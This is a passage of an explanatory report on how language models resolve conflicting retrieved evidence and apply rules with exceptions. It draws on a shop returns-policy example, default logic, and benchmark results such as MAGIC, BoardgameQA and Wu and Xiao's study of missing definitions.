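When passages conflict, models appear to choose between them based on relatively superficial features. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) used ConflictingQA, a dataset of disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, paired with real web pages that support opposite answers. The paper compared features of the pages whose answers models adopted, and altered pages to see what made them more persuasive. Some features were stylistic, such as whether a page cites scientific references or sounds confident, while others measured the page's relevance to the question.

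Relevance to the question did far more to make a page convincing than references, a confident tone or more information, which tended to make no difference or even made the page slightly less convincing. This is worrying for anyone who expects a model to weigh sources as an expert would, since a page can match a question closely and still be wrong. At the shop, a model might well find a forgotten help page headed "Can I return a kettle?" more convincing than a current policy that never mentions kettles.

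The models in that experiment date from early 2024 or before, and web pages give only indirect signs of credibility. Schuster and colleagues found that models prefer government sources. This finding and the experiment's result could both hold if models respond to an explicit label but make little use of the footnotes and tone that a person would use to judge credibility.

#### Repetition and order

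Repetition could reverse the source preferences in the tests by Schuster and colleagues, and it is a strong influence elsewhere too. In earlier work that Östling and Kurfalı summarise, models tended to choose the name that appeared more often, and individual models also preferred some invented names to others for no evident reason. However, telling the 2024 models to go with the majority changed their accuracy on conflicting snippets by only about two percentage points, raising it for Claude 3 and Phi-3 and lowering it for GPT-4o-mini. There was often no majority to follow, since only 29% of the conflicting questions had an answer that at least half of the snippets supported. Restricting GPT-4o-mini to trusted sources didn't help either.

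The order of the passages has usually had little effect, at least with two short ones. Qwen 0.8B used the first and second documents almost equally often. When Lee and colleagues swapped the passages in their test of conflict detection, the scores of three of the four models they retested changed by less than two points, while Mixtral's rose by 8.5 points.

#### Language

Östling and Kurfalı designed their bilingual texts to test whether language affects which of two conflicting names a model chooses. Each text had a second version in which the two conflicting sentences, and the articles around them, swapped languages. If a model chose the name that appeared in English in both versions, even though it was a different name each time, language had probably determined the choice.

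With the longest texts, GPT-5.2 picked the English name both times in 80 of the comparisons between English and Russian, and the Russian name both times in 6. Most of the other models also tended to pass over Russian, although they had no comparable trouble reading it when they were given only Russian text. Chinese and Western models behaved similarly. The answer also depended on the language of the question. In comparisons that language decided, GPT-5.2 chose the Russian name 67% of the time when the question was in Russian and 9% to 20% of the time when it was in one of the other languages.

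Östling and Kurfalı consider language a minor influence and estimate that something else decides at least 90% of cases. This estimate seems to be a mistake, because they divide the count for one pair of languages by 1,200, the number of comparisons for all ten pairs, when each pair has only 120. By their own counts, exchanging the languages changed GPT-5.2's answer in 86 of the 120 English and Russian comparisons, and in 649 of the 1,200 overall (54%). For Gemma 3 27B, the overall figure is 33%. A few of these changes will be due to chance, but language is evidently a major factor in this test.

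#### Text and structured data

The form of the evidence can also matter. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) combined ordinary text with triples, which are facts written as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (kettle, return period, 30 days). When the evidence agreed, Qwen3-8B gave exactly the expected answer 76.3% of the time. Conflicting text lowered this to 52.4%, and conflicting triples lowered it to 7.6%. The model may treat triples as more firmly established than prose, or triples may be easier to copy from. If a shop keeps its return periods in a database and its policy in prose, an assistant might respond differently to an error in the database than to one in the policy.

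### Conflicts that appear only after several steps

P1 and P4 contradict each other directly. Suppose instead that the shop had no P4, but one page required a returns label for every refund and another said that labels expire 14 days after purchase. Neither page states a return period, so a reader would have to combine them to see that they contradict the 30 days in P1.

Lee and colleagues built *MAGIC*, the 2025 benchmark, largely around conflicts of this kind. They took small networks of connected facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples. OpenAI's o3-mini proposed changes that would contradict a network, people removed poor suggestions, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the original and altered versions as two passages. In one example, the original fact is that the Brazilian state of Tocantins contains the town of Novo Jardim. The altered version states that Tocantins borders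 Mato Grosso, which contains Novo Jardim. The reader has to infer the contradiction from the fact that a town in one state can't also be in its neighbour.

Of the 1,080 cases, 588 need several steps like this and 492 need only one. Five models had to report whether the passages conflicted and where. The prompt guided them through the task step by step, and o1 is also designed to reason before answering. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model detected a conflict and the percentage in which it correctly located every conflicting part.

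| Model | Detected | Located |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.6 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.9 | 37.9 |
| o1 | 68.1 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60.3 | 42.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.9 | 17.4 |

Models had more trouble detecting conflicts that took several steps of reasoning than direct ones, and much more trouble locating them. When a pair of passages contained more conflicts, models noticed more easily that something was wrong but found it harder to identify every conflict. Longer passages lowered both detection and location scores. A step-by-step prompt scored up to 39 points higher than a plain yes-or-no question. Llama's high detection score overstates its performance, because it failed to respond in 47.4% of its runs and the score covers only the rest.

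Every case in *MAGIC* contains at least one conflict, so a model that always reported a conflict would get full marks for detection. This makes o1's modest result hard to interpret, because it often answered "no conflict" when the contradiction was debatable. That loses points here but might be the right policy for a returns desk whose pages mostly agree. The location score is a better guide, because a model can't earn it just by reporting a conflict every time. Locating the conflict is also more useful in an assistant, since telling a customer "Our pages conflict" doesn't help much unless the assistant can point to the two figures, 14 days and 30 days. All these models are now well out of date, and current ones may not fail at the same rate.

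### Ambiguity, misinformation and noise together

Search results can disagree for several reasons at once. Suppose a customer asks about "the Aurora", and the shop sells both a kettle and a lamp with that name. One page gives the correct return period for the kettle, another gives the correct but different period for the lamp, a third is forged and gives a false period, and a fourth is about delivery. The assistant should keep the kettle and lamp periods separate, reject the forged page and ignore the delivery page.

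*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) introduced RAMDocs, a dataset that combines ambiguous questions with documents containing misinformation or irrelevant material. Earlier work had mostly studied these problems separately, but a remedy for one can worsen another. A model that reports every answer it finds handles ambiguity well but repeats the misinformation, while one that gives only the best-supported answer may leave out other correct answers along with the false ones.

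The same work proposes MADAM-RAG, a method in which several language-model agents debate the merits of an answer over several rounds. A debate can bring out reasons that a single pass would miss, for instance that two of the periods belong to different products. It can't supply evidence that the documents lack, so if two agents reached agreement about P1 and P4, it would come more from repeated argument than from the passages.

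### False stories in deployed search assistants

Commercial assistants search the live web, where some of the conflicting pages are meant to deceive. In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested how such products handle foreign propaganda (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

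The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 replies, or 7%. All six chatbots recognized the false premise about the monastery. The search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages of results, or 15%, even though a page failed only if its relevant links gave only false information. A page with one true link and several false ones passed, leaving the user to sort out the conflict.

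The 62 AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the ordinary links, though they still debunked most of the stories. Google's summaries appeared for all but three questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the replies counted as failures still gave useful context and links.

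This test measured factual accuracy. A chatbot that rejected the story about the monastery may have found a reliable report, recognised the story from training, or both, and the scores don't distinguish between these. Research by Morgan Wack and others, which Abu-Fadel also describes, suggests that the available pages affect the results. Models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed. Some of that difference may be due to corrections in the training data.

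Results also depend on the product and the topic. Mediaweek's *Study: Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026) reports another NewsGuard audit from the same month, which tested seven Chinese chatbots on ten false claims that Chinese state media or pro-China accounts had spread. The chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time.

Some of the errors involve citations that look sound. NewsGuard reports that DeepSeek, when asked in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of the population had. Microsoft's Copilot cited a site from a network of fake news outlets. Both answers may well have been faithful to the pages they cited. Meta AI made a different mistake in the NPR test by attributing a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France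 to the magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such thing. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine.

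## What follows from a rule with exceptions, and what a missing passage changes

P1 and P4 give different return periods for the same goods, so they can't both be the shop's current policy. A shop can follow both P1 and P2, although they also seem to disagree, since P1 lets customers return any item within 30 days and P2 excludes opened earphones. Most people would readily read P2 as an exception to P1.

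### Strict and defeasible rules

A problem arises if we read P1 as true of every item without exception. P2 is then true of every opened pair of earphones, and together they imply that no customer has an opened pair less than 30 days old. When a customer writes in about an opened pair on day 10, the reader can derive both "yes" and "no". The cautious methods for contradictory premises would leave the question open, as they do for the kettle, although the right answer is no.

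A defeasible rule holds unless further information defeats it. If P1 is read as defeasible, it covers the ordinary cases and P2 makes an exception for one kind of case, so the two passages do not contradict each other.

One sign of an exception is that both passages still have an effect when the narrower one takes priority. If P2 takes priority over P1, P1 still covers everything else, including kettles and unopened earphones, whereas if P1 took priority, P2 would never change an answer. P1 and P4 fail this test because whichever takes priority, the other's time limit no longer matters.

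The term "defeasible" comes from law. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* says that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced it in 1948. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, Hart observed that certain conditions can defeat the claim that a contract exists, even when the standard definition of a contract is satisfied. A judge also has to decide from the facts the two parties present, which may be incomplete, and a model that answers from retrieved passages is in much the same position.

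### Generic statements

Everyday language is full of defeasible rules. "Birds fly" is true although penguins don't, and linguists call such sentences generics. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe them as generalisations about kinds, or members of kinds, that contain no word such as "every", "some" or "typically". Generics vary in strength. "Squares have four sides" has no exceptions, "ducks lay eggs" applies only to some ducks, and "pit bulls attack children" can be accepted as true because of a few cases.

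A generic statement can be false even when it holds for most members of a group. Kirkpatrick and Sterken point out that "Canadians are right-handed" is false, although most Canadians are right-handed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives the similar example of "books are paperbacks", which is false but becomes true if one adds "usually".

"Most" can give a count or describe what is normal. *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning* (Reiter and Criscuolo, 1980) compares "most voters prefer Carter" with "most birds fly". Someone told that Maureen is a voter wouldn't assume that she prefers Carter, because the first sentence only gives a count, but someone told that Polly is a bird would assume that she flies, because the second describes a normal bird.

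P1 contains the word "any", so it isn't a generic in form. People still read it as open to exceptions, partly because they know that a shop's returns policy puts a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another. An assistant needs the same background knowledge to answer faithfully.

### Conclusions that an added passage can withdraw

In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Logicians call this property monotony. If Σ is a set of premises, φ a conclusion and ⊢ means "has as a consequence", then

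if Σ ⊢ φ, then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊢ φ

for any further premises Σ′. Reasoning with defeasible rules lacks this property, so logicians call it non-monotonic. The table shows how the answer about opened earphones on day 10 changes as the reader receives more of the policy.

| Passages read | Working earphones | Faulty earphones |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | yes | yes |
| P1, P2 | no | no |
| P1, P2, P3 | no | yes |

In every row, the reader's answer is the right one to draw from that row's passages, and P1 remains the shop's general rule.

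Some weaker guarantees usually remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) lists two that many logicians regard as central, cut and cautious monotony. Together they mean that adding a statement that already follows from the premises does not change what else follows. A page that only repeated what P1 and P2 already imply about working earphones would not change any other answer.

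### Default rules in symbols

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, proposed a logic for conclusions of this kind, and the journal version followed in 1980. Its basic tool is the default rule, which in simplified notation has the form

α(x) : β(x) / γ(x)

For any x, if one believes α(x), and β(x) is consistent with everything else one believes, then one may believe γ(x). The second condition makes the rule defeasible, because new information can make β(x) inconsistent with one's other beliefs.

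To apply this to the shop, let I(x) mean that x is an item within the return period, O(x) that x is an opened pair of earphones, and R(x) that the customer may return x. The sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". P1 and P2 become

- D1: I(x) : R(x) / R(x)
- D2: O(x) : ¬R(x) / ¬R(x)

The customer's earphones, e, are within the period and opened, so I(e) and O(e) are facts. A reader who starts with D1 finds nothing that contradicts R(e) and concludes that the customer may return the earphones. The reader then cannot apply D2, because its conclusion, ¬R(e), contradicts R(e). A reader who starts with D2 instead concludes ¬R(e) and cannot apply D1.

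Each of these finished sets of beliefs is called an extension. Roughly, an extension contains the facts, whatever follows from them in classical logic, and the conclusion of every default rule whose first part is in the set and whose middle part is consistent with it. In Reiter's logic, every extension is an acceptable set of beliefs. The two plain defaults therefore permit either "yes" or "no", which leaves us no better off than P1 and P4 did.

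#### Building in the exception

Reiter and Criscuolo found the same problem in ordinary examples. Canadians are typically native English speakers, Quebecois typically are not, and all Quebecois are Canadians, so a given Quebecois produces two extensions although only one is sensible. Their repair is to write the exception into the general rule. For the shop it would be

- D1′: I(x) : R(x) ∧ ¬O(x) / R(x)

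Because O(e) is a fact, the middle part of D1′ is inconsistent with what the reader believes, so D1′ can't apply. Only D2 applies, so there is one extension and the answer is no. D1′ still works for a kettle, because nothing suggests that the kettle is an opened pair of earphones, and the reader doesn't have to prove that it isn't.

If a customer asks only "Can I return my earphones?", D1′ yields "yes" because nobody has mentioned opening them. That is a reasonable provisional belief but a poor reply, because the customer knows whether the earphones have been opened and the assistant doesn't. The assistant should mention P2 or ask whether they have been opened.

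P3 requires another default and another built-in exception. If F(x) means that x is faulty, then

- D2′: O(x) : ¬R(x) ∧ ¬F(x) / ¬R(x)
- D3: F(x) : R(x) / R(x)

For faulty earphones, O(e) blocks D1′ and F(e) blocks D2′. D3 applies, so the answer changes back to yes. For working earphones, D2′ still applies, so the answer remains no.

Reiter and Criscuolo call the use of rules with built-in exceptions "particularly unpleasant". Theories that contain only plain defaults always have at least one extension, but a theory with built-in exceptions may have none. In practice, the shop would also have to rewrite P1 every time it added an exception somewhere else.

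#### Priorities and strict exceptions

A priority avoids the rewriting. In the version that Tachmazidis, Batsakis and Antoniou (2024), in *Benchmarking Defeasible Reasoning with Large Language Models*, use to test models, a theory consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation, written with the sign >. The shop could keep its three plain rules and add D2 > D1 and D3 > D2. When two rules lead to opposite conclusions, the superior one prevails. (Their system isn't Reiter's, but the effect on this example is the same.)

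Another option is to make the exception strict. The computer scientist Antoniou gives an example from German law, under which the authorities usually expel a foreigner who has committed a crime, but not a political refugee. The general rule is a default, and the exception is an ordinary implication, with no consistency condition, that makes the default inapplicable to refugees. This approach would fail for P2, because a strict P2 would prevent P3 from restoring the right of return. In a chain of exceptions, every rule except the last has to be defeasible.

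### Priority to the more specific rule

Real policy pages seldom rank their rules, so the reader has to work out which one takes priority. The usual method is the specificity principle, by which a rule about a narrower class overrides a conflicting rule about a wider one. Penguins are a kind of bird, so "penguins don't fly" overrides "birds fly". Likewise, opened earphones are a kind of item, so P2 overrides P1.

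The principle also applies when an exception has its own exception. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mammals generally do not fly, bats are mammals that do, and baby bats are bats that do not. The narrowest rule applies to a baby bat, so the conclusion is that it does not fly.

Sometimes most, but not all, of the narrower class belongs to the wider one. College students are usually adults, for example, whereas penguins are always birds. Kirkpatrick and Sterken still accept the inference from "adults are employed" and "college students are not employed" that a particular student has no job, but they consider it less secure than the one about penguins.

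P3 overrides P2 because it covers faulty items "whether or not" the customer has opened them. Opening is the only ground P2 gives for refusing a return, and P3 removes that ground for faulty goods. If P3 had read only "customers may return faulty items", the case for "yes" would be noticeably weaker. Specificity can't explain the override, because faulty items and opened earphones overlap but neither class contains the other.

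According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pollock accepted specificity only for certain statistical inferences, such as when most As are Bs but most As that are also Cs are not. A returns policy isn't a statistic, so this special case doesn't cover it. But there is a separate reason to apply specificity to P1 and P2. P2 would otherwise have no effect, and a shop presumably intends the rules it publishes to have an effect.

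A reader also has to decide how far an exception extends. Suppose another page gives every item a two-year guarantee. The sensible reading is that P2 concerns only returns, so the guarantee still covers opened earphones. A very cautious reader might doubt this because opened earphones are an exception to the returns rule. Logicians say a logic has the drowning problem when an exception to one rule also blocks unrelated conclusions.

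### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Pollock used the term "defeater" for any information that can force someone to withdraw a defeasible conclusion, and he distinguished two kinds. One kind, a rebutting defeater, is a reason to deny the conclusion. If someone has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white, the sight of a black swan is a rebutting defeater. P2 is a rebutting defeater when a reader has concluded from P1 that the customer may return opened earphones.

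An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. In Pollock's example, Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, and Simon, a reliable acquaintance, then says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark removes the reason for relying on Herbert, but it gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since Herbert might be right by accident.

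A banner on P4 that read "We no longer update this page" would be an undercutting defeater. It would weaken P4 as evidence of current policy without showing that the 14-day limit is wrong. P1 would then be the only good evidence about the period, so the assistant could tell the customer with the unopened kettle that day 20 is fine. A retrieval system that splits pages may well separate such a banner from the text it applies to.

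The labels "support" and "contradict" don't cover this kind of evidence. The banner neither supports nor contradicts a claim about returning a kettle on day 20, so a grader who looked at it alone would label it irrelevant.

When a defeater is itself defeated, the original conclusion can hold again. Simon's remark removes Herbert's objection, so the first observer is again free to believe that all swans are white. P3 has a similar effect on P2, but it also independently gives the customer a right of return.

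### When two exceptions overlap

Suppose the shop adds two rules before Christmas:

- **P5.** Customers may return sale items only within 7 days.
- **P6.** Customers may return gifts within 60 days.

A customer has received an unopened kettle as a gift, and the giver bought it in the sale. It is now day 20. P4 aside, P5 and P6 are both exceptions to the 30 days in P1, and they lead to opposite answers. Neither rule is more specific, because many sale items aren't gifts and many gifts don't come from the sale. Testing whether both rules keep some effect doesn't help either, because if P5 takes priority, P6 still covers gifts bought at full price, and if P6 takes priority, P5 still covers sale items that people buy for themselves.

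P1 cannot break the tie between P5 and P6, even though its 30-day period would also permit a return on day 20. P5 and P6 each replace that period for the goods they cover, and both cover this kettle.

Logicians know this problem as the Nixon diamond. Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Reiter and Criscuolo recommend drawing no conclusion about whether he was a pacifist, and get that result by adding an exception for the other group to each rule. The encyclopedia's entry on non-monotonic logic distinguishes a sceptical reasoner, who accepts neither conclusion, from a credulous one, who treats each as permissible and may then choose on other grounds. Pollock reaches the sceptical result through what he calls collective defeat. If one reliable person says that it is raining and another says that it isn't, each statement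 defeats the other, and one should withhold belief about whether it is raining.

When two rules overlap, one sometimes prevails. Reiter and Criscuolo give the example of an adult who is a full-time student. Adults typically have jobs and full-time students typically don't, but people would assume that this person has no job. Similarly, an experienced shop worker might argue that P6 should prevail because people often receive gifts some time after the purchase. That may be what the shop intended, but the argument relies on a guess about the purpose of P6, and the assistant should say so if it uses it.

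The customer can still get a definite answer about earlier days. On day 5, both P5 and P6 allow the return, though they disagree about the period. Logicians call a result that follows from each of two conflicting arguments a floating conclusion, and they disagree about whether to accept it. One definition of sceptical reasoning accepts the day 5 return because every acceptable set of arguments contains some argument for it. A stricter definition rejects it because the same argument must appear in every set. The philosopher John Horty, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would accept floating conclusions when the conclusion is valuable and an error would do little harm. Acceptance seems safe here, since P1 would allow a return on day 5 even if neither exception applied.

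A faithful reply would therefore be "You can return it up to day 7. After that, our sale rule doesn't allow returns but our gift rule allows them until day 60, so please ask us first." This has the same form as the reply about P1 and P4 because the exceptions conflict with each other.

### What a missing passage changes

If a reader draws only classically valid conclusions from true premises, a missing premise can leave a question unanswered but can't make an answer false. When the reader also relies on defeasible rules, a missing premise can lead to a false answer. For example, if the search misses P3, the assistant wrongly turns away the customer with faulty earphones.

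Retrieving more of the policy doesn't always help. P1 alone would have led to the right answer for that customer, so improving the search just enough to also find P2 would make the system do worse on this question. This can happen more often with longer chains of exceptions.

A definition can limit a rule much as an exception does. Wu and Xiao studied this in November 2026 with questions whose answers depend on the special meaning a document gives a word. In one distribution contract, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an attached exhibit, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Under the definition, the distributor doesn't have to report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. GPT-5.6-terra got this wrong when it was given only the reporting clause, and right when it was also given the definition.

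Retrieval often fails to supply the definition. In Wu and Xiao's experiments on commercial contracts, the search returned eight passages per question, but only 29% to 44% of these sets included the relevant definition. They say this is partly because the person writing the reporting clause expects readers to know the definitions already, and so has no reason to repeat them there.

The loss in accuracy was smaller than one might expect from those percentages. In a test with 1,200 contract questions, accuracy was 82.1% with the retrieved passages alone and 88.2% after the system added the definition of every defined term it detected. Evidently many of the questions didn't depend on a missing definition, or the model could guess it.

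#### Errors with and without the definition

The main experiments don't use retrieval; the model is either given the definition directly or not given it. Each question has four options. The most controlled set uses vocabulary that Wu and Xiao made up for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some terms are common words with a new meaning, some are invented words, and some keep their usual meaning. Other questions come from contracts, the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities, and the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange.

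Current models can follow a definition when they are given one. On 1,244 human-written items that each state a new meaning for a word, GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%. The paper doesn't report whether the GPT models could reason before answering. Without the definition, models made many more errors on the made-up vocabulary. The table gives the percentage of 456 questions that each model got wrong.

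| Type of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2 | 36.5 |
| Invented word | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Word with its usual meaning | 14.8 | 4.2 |
| All terms | 28.5 | 18.2 |

With a short definition drafted from the source, the overall error rates dropped to 2.9% and 1.8%. Familiar words cause more errors than invented ones, probably because the model already has a meaning to fall back on. If unfamiliarity were the main problem, invented words should cause the most errors, since they are the rarest.

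#### Whether the model gives any warning

Wu and Xiao tested whether asking a model several times, or asking how sure it is, catches these errors. They gave DeepSeek V4 Flash 761 questions, without written reasoning, and its first answer was wrong on 229. When they drew ten more answers to each of these 229 questions, the model repeated the same wrong answer all ten times on 93, and the majority was still wrong on 142.

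In another 61 of the 229 cases where the first answer was wrong, all ten further answers were correct. This is surprising because the first answer was supposed to be the model's most likely one. If the model picks its answer in a single step, any other option has a probability of at most one half, so the chance of drawing it ten times in a row is below one in a thousand. The first run and the later ones therefore probably differed in some other way, and the benefit of voting, which corrected 38% of the errors, may be overstated.

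Wu and Xiao used AUROC to measure how well a signal warns of errors. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the 456 questions, disagreement among the ten answers scored 0.616 and stated confidence scored 0.617. For common words with new meanings, the scores were 0.557 and 0.463, both close to chance.

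Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that reports its own confidence, did little better without definitions, scoring between 0.636 and 0.660 on three of the question sets. With definitions, its confidence identified its remaining errors much better, scoring 0.790 to 0.868. The definitions also changed which questions it got wrong, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but we would expect this pattern if a model's confidence reflects ordinary difficulty but not a missing definition. Neither test covered GPT-6-astra, and a stronger model's confidence could be better at identifying errors caused by missing definitions.

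Asking a second model is also of limited use, because the two models often make the same errors. On the made-up vocabulary, DeepSeek V4 Flash made 78% of the errors that GPT-6-astra made, compared with an expected 29% if their errors were independent.

#### What the definitions repaired

On the made-up vocabulary, giving DeepSeek V4 Flash the source's definition raised its accuracy from 69.9% to 96.6%. When the model wrote a definition from what it already knew, its accuracy was only 70.8%, because that definition corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. Some of the gain from the source's definition may come from matching words, since the right option often shared vocabulary with the definition. On 180 questions that passed a check for such overlap, accuracy still rose from 61.7% to 91.1%.

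Definitions helped much less in real contracts. Without the definition, GPT-5.6-terra answered 320 of 1,500 questions wrongly. Adding it corrected 163 of these, about half, but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones, so accuracy rose only from 78.7% to 84.0%. One reason is that a definition may refer to another text, such as an exhibit, which the model doesn't have. On a separate set of 671 contract questions built around the definitions, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 98.2% with the original wording. The correction rate of about half therefore reflects one way of writing the questions, not a general limit on how much definitions help.

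#### Weaknesses of the answer keys

Language models wrote most of the questions and the answers that counted as correct. To check these answers, Wu and Xiao had two other models compare 20 questions from each source with the original text. Both models supported the answers to 18 of the 20 questions about made-up vocabulary, 13 about contracts, 5 about the exchange and 3 about Reddit.

One of the researchers then reviewed 27 questions and found the stored answer supported in 10, unsupported or invalid in 14, and borderline in 3. Some defects were obvious, such as a question whose options were just the letters A to D with no text, and another that treated a step as required when the contract only permitted it. The checking models had disagreed on 17 of the 27, so one can't infer that half of all the questions are bad. Removing the 14 faulty questions barely changed how well the researchers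 could predict which questions models get wrong, but most of the other questions remain unchecked.

The questions with made-up vocabulary are the most trustworthy part. When given a definition, GPT-6-astra agreed with the stored answers more than 98% of the time, which would be hard to explain if many of them were wrong. The contract questions lack similar evidence. An error that remained after the model received the definition may be due to a faulty question, and a model that labelled the 157 remaining errors attributed 39 to this cause.

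The study also doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice. On two existing sets of human-written contract tasks, adding definitions raised scores by at most 1.1 percentage points. Those tasks are mostly about what a clause contains, and seldom require deciding whether a particular case falls under a defined term.

### Recognising that the context is insufficient

Some gaps are easy to see, such as the lack of a passage on gift wrapping or the missing carpooling figure in the FaithEval example. Wu and Xiao describe related work on such gaps. Atanasova and colleagues (2022) removed pieces of evidence from fact-checking examples and tested whether models could detect if the rest was sufficient. A more recent system, MIGRES, has a model identify which facts are still missing to answer a multi-step question, so that it can search for them.

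A missing exception is harder to recognise because the passages seem to answer the question completely. P1 alone leads to a definite but wrong answer about whether a customer can return opened earphones. A model could score perfectly on questions like the one about gift wrapping and still fail on this one. Wu and Xiao accept that a reader may be unable to infer an exception from a passage that doesn't hint at it.

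There is often a hint that a passage is missing. Contracts usually capitalise the terms they define, so an experienced lawyer who sees "Trademarks" will look for a definition, even though the capital letter doesn't reveal that the definition is narrow. Phrases such as "subject to section 4" and "except as stated below" are clearer hints. Wu and Xiao found that their models' confidence didn't reveal that a definition was missing. The models had to choose one of four options and could not search, ask a question or decline to answer, so the results don't show whether a model with a search tool would look the term up.

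A reader who finds no exception in the evidence must also decide whether to conclude that none exists. Travel agents who find no direct flight in their database tell the client that there is none because they assume the database is complete, which logicians call the closed-world assumption. An assistant that receives the shop's whole policy with every question can reasonably make the same assumption and conclude that a return is allowed if no rule forbids it. It has much less reason to do so if it receives only four passages out of several hundred.

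The assistant could add "as far as I can tell from these pages" to every reply, but since any defeasible conclusion might have an unseen exception, customers would soon learn nothing from the phrase. A warning is more useful when something specific suggests a gap, such as a passage that refers to a section the search did not return. Otherwise, searching again for exceptions to the rule it is about to apply would help the customer more, provided that the burden of an extra search is small compared with the harm of a wrongly refused return.

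## How accurately models apply rules with exceptions

Recent models usually reach the right answer when they have a few short rules in front of them and one makes an exception to another. They do much worse when they have to pick the relevant rules out of a long list, or when the answer depends on several rules in a row. An assistant can go wrong with the shop's exceptions in at least four ways:

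- It misses the exception, answers from P1 alone and accepts opened earphones.
- It finds P2 but gets it backwards, and refuses a pair because the customer has not opened it.
- It over-applies P2 and refuses an opened kettle, although P2 covers only earphones.
- It loses its way in the chain, so that it applies P2 to faulty earphones and never reaches P3.

### Rules with stated priorities

Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *BoardgameQA*, which they believed was the first test to combine contradictory rules with several steps of reasoning. Each problem gives facts about a board game, some rules, and which rules take priority. The model has to decide whether a statement is proved, disproved or unknown.

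In one problem, the frog has $81, the lion $48 and the dog $3. Rule R1 makes the frog build a power plant near the cat's fields if it has more money than the lion and the dog together. Rule R2 stops anyone who attacks those fields from building there, and it takes priority over R1. R1 applies because the frog has more than the lion and the dog's combined $51. Nothing in the facts shows that the frog attacks the fields, so under the closed-world assumption R2 doesn't apply and the frog builds the plant.

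A program writes each problem by working backwards from a conclusion. It picks a rule that would establish the conclusion, then treats that rule's conditions as further conclusions to establish, down to a chosen depth. At any step it may add a rule with the opposite conclusion. The rule behind the right answer may have priority, as P3 has over P2 for faulty earphones, in which case a reader who has found it can ignore the opposing rule. The opposing rule may instead have priority but have a condition that isn't met. For unopened earphones, for example, the reader has to check that P2 doesn't apply before relying on P1.

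Models in 2023 applied rules with exceptions poorly, especially when given only a few worked examples. Training on such problems helped, but performance stayed weak. Newer models can do much better. In September 2026, *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık et al., 2026) reported that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, answered 92.8% of BoardgameQA test questions correctly when it could reason before answering.

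### A single exception

In August 2025, Kirkpatrick and Sterken published tests of 28 models, all from before 2025 and none trained to reason before answering. The tests cover 20 patterns of default reasoning, with 20 examples of each. A typical question is whether one can reasonably infer from "Dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog" that David has a tail. In the main condition, the models had to answer only yes or no.

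Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0% on 15 patterns that experts agree about, where guessing would score 50%. Seven models scored close to chance and three scored far below chance. The results were similar when the examples used invented kinds such as "zarpies", so the models were probably not just recalling facts about real kinds such as dogs.

One pattern tests whether models apply an exception too broadly. The model is told that heavy blocks are on the table, that blocks A and B are heavy, and that A is not on the table. The exception concerns only A, so the model should still infer that B is on the table. Most of the stronger models did, but average accuracy across all 28 models was only 59.2%. A model would make the same mistake at the shop if it doubted that kettles are returnable because opened earphones aren't.

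A high score also doesn't prove that a model understood the rule as one with exceptions. When models were asked whether the conclusion "deductively" follows, the right answer changed to no, because David might be a dog without a tail. On this simplest pattern, the models averaged 80.5% on the ordinary question and 25.1% on the deductive one, so many evidently said yes to both.

#### Reasoning before the answer

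Asking for chain-of-thought lowered accuracy in 14 of the 18 models that had scored above 75%. Average accuracy across the 18 fell by 11.1 percentage points. Three older open models (two versions of Llama 2 and Yi 34B) lost more than 30 points each and account for over half of the total loss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed, and one version of GPT-4o gained 17.4 points.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the wrong replies from three models. In some, the model treated a generic as a universal statement, so that a single exception refuted it. In others, it required a deductive proof, relied too heavily on statistics, or reasoned well step by step but gave a conclusion that didn't match. Reasoning could plausibly lead a model away from a right answer in these ways, but the finding is a poor guide to models that developers have since trained to reason.

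#### DEFREASING

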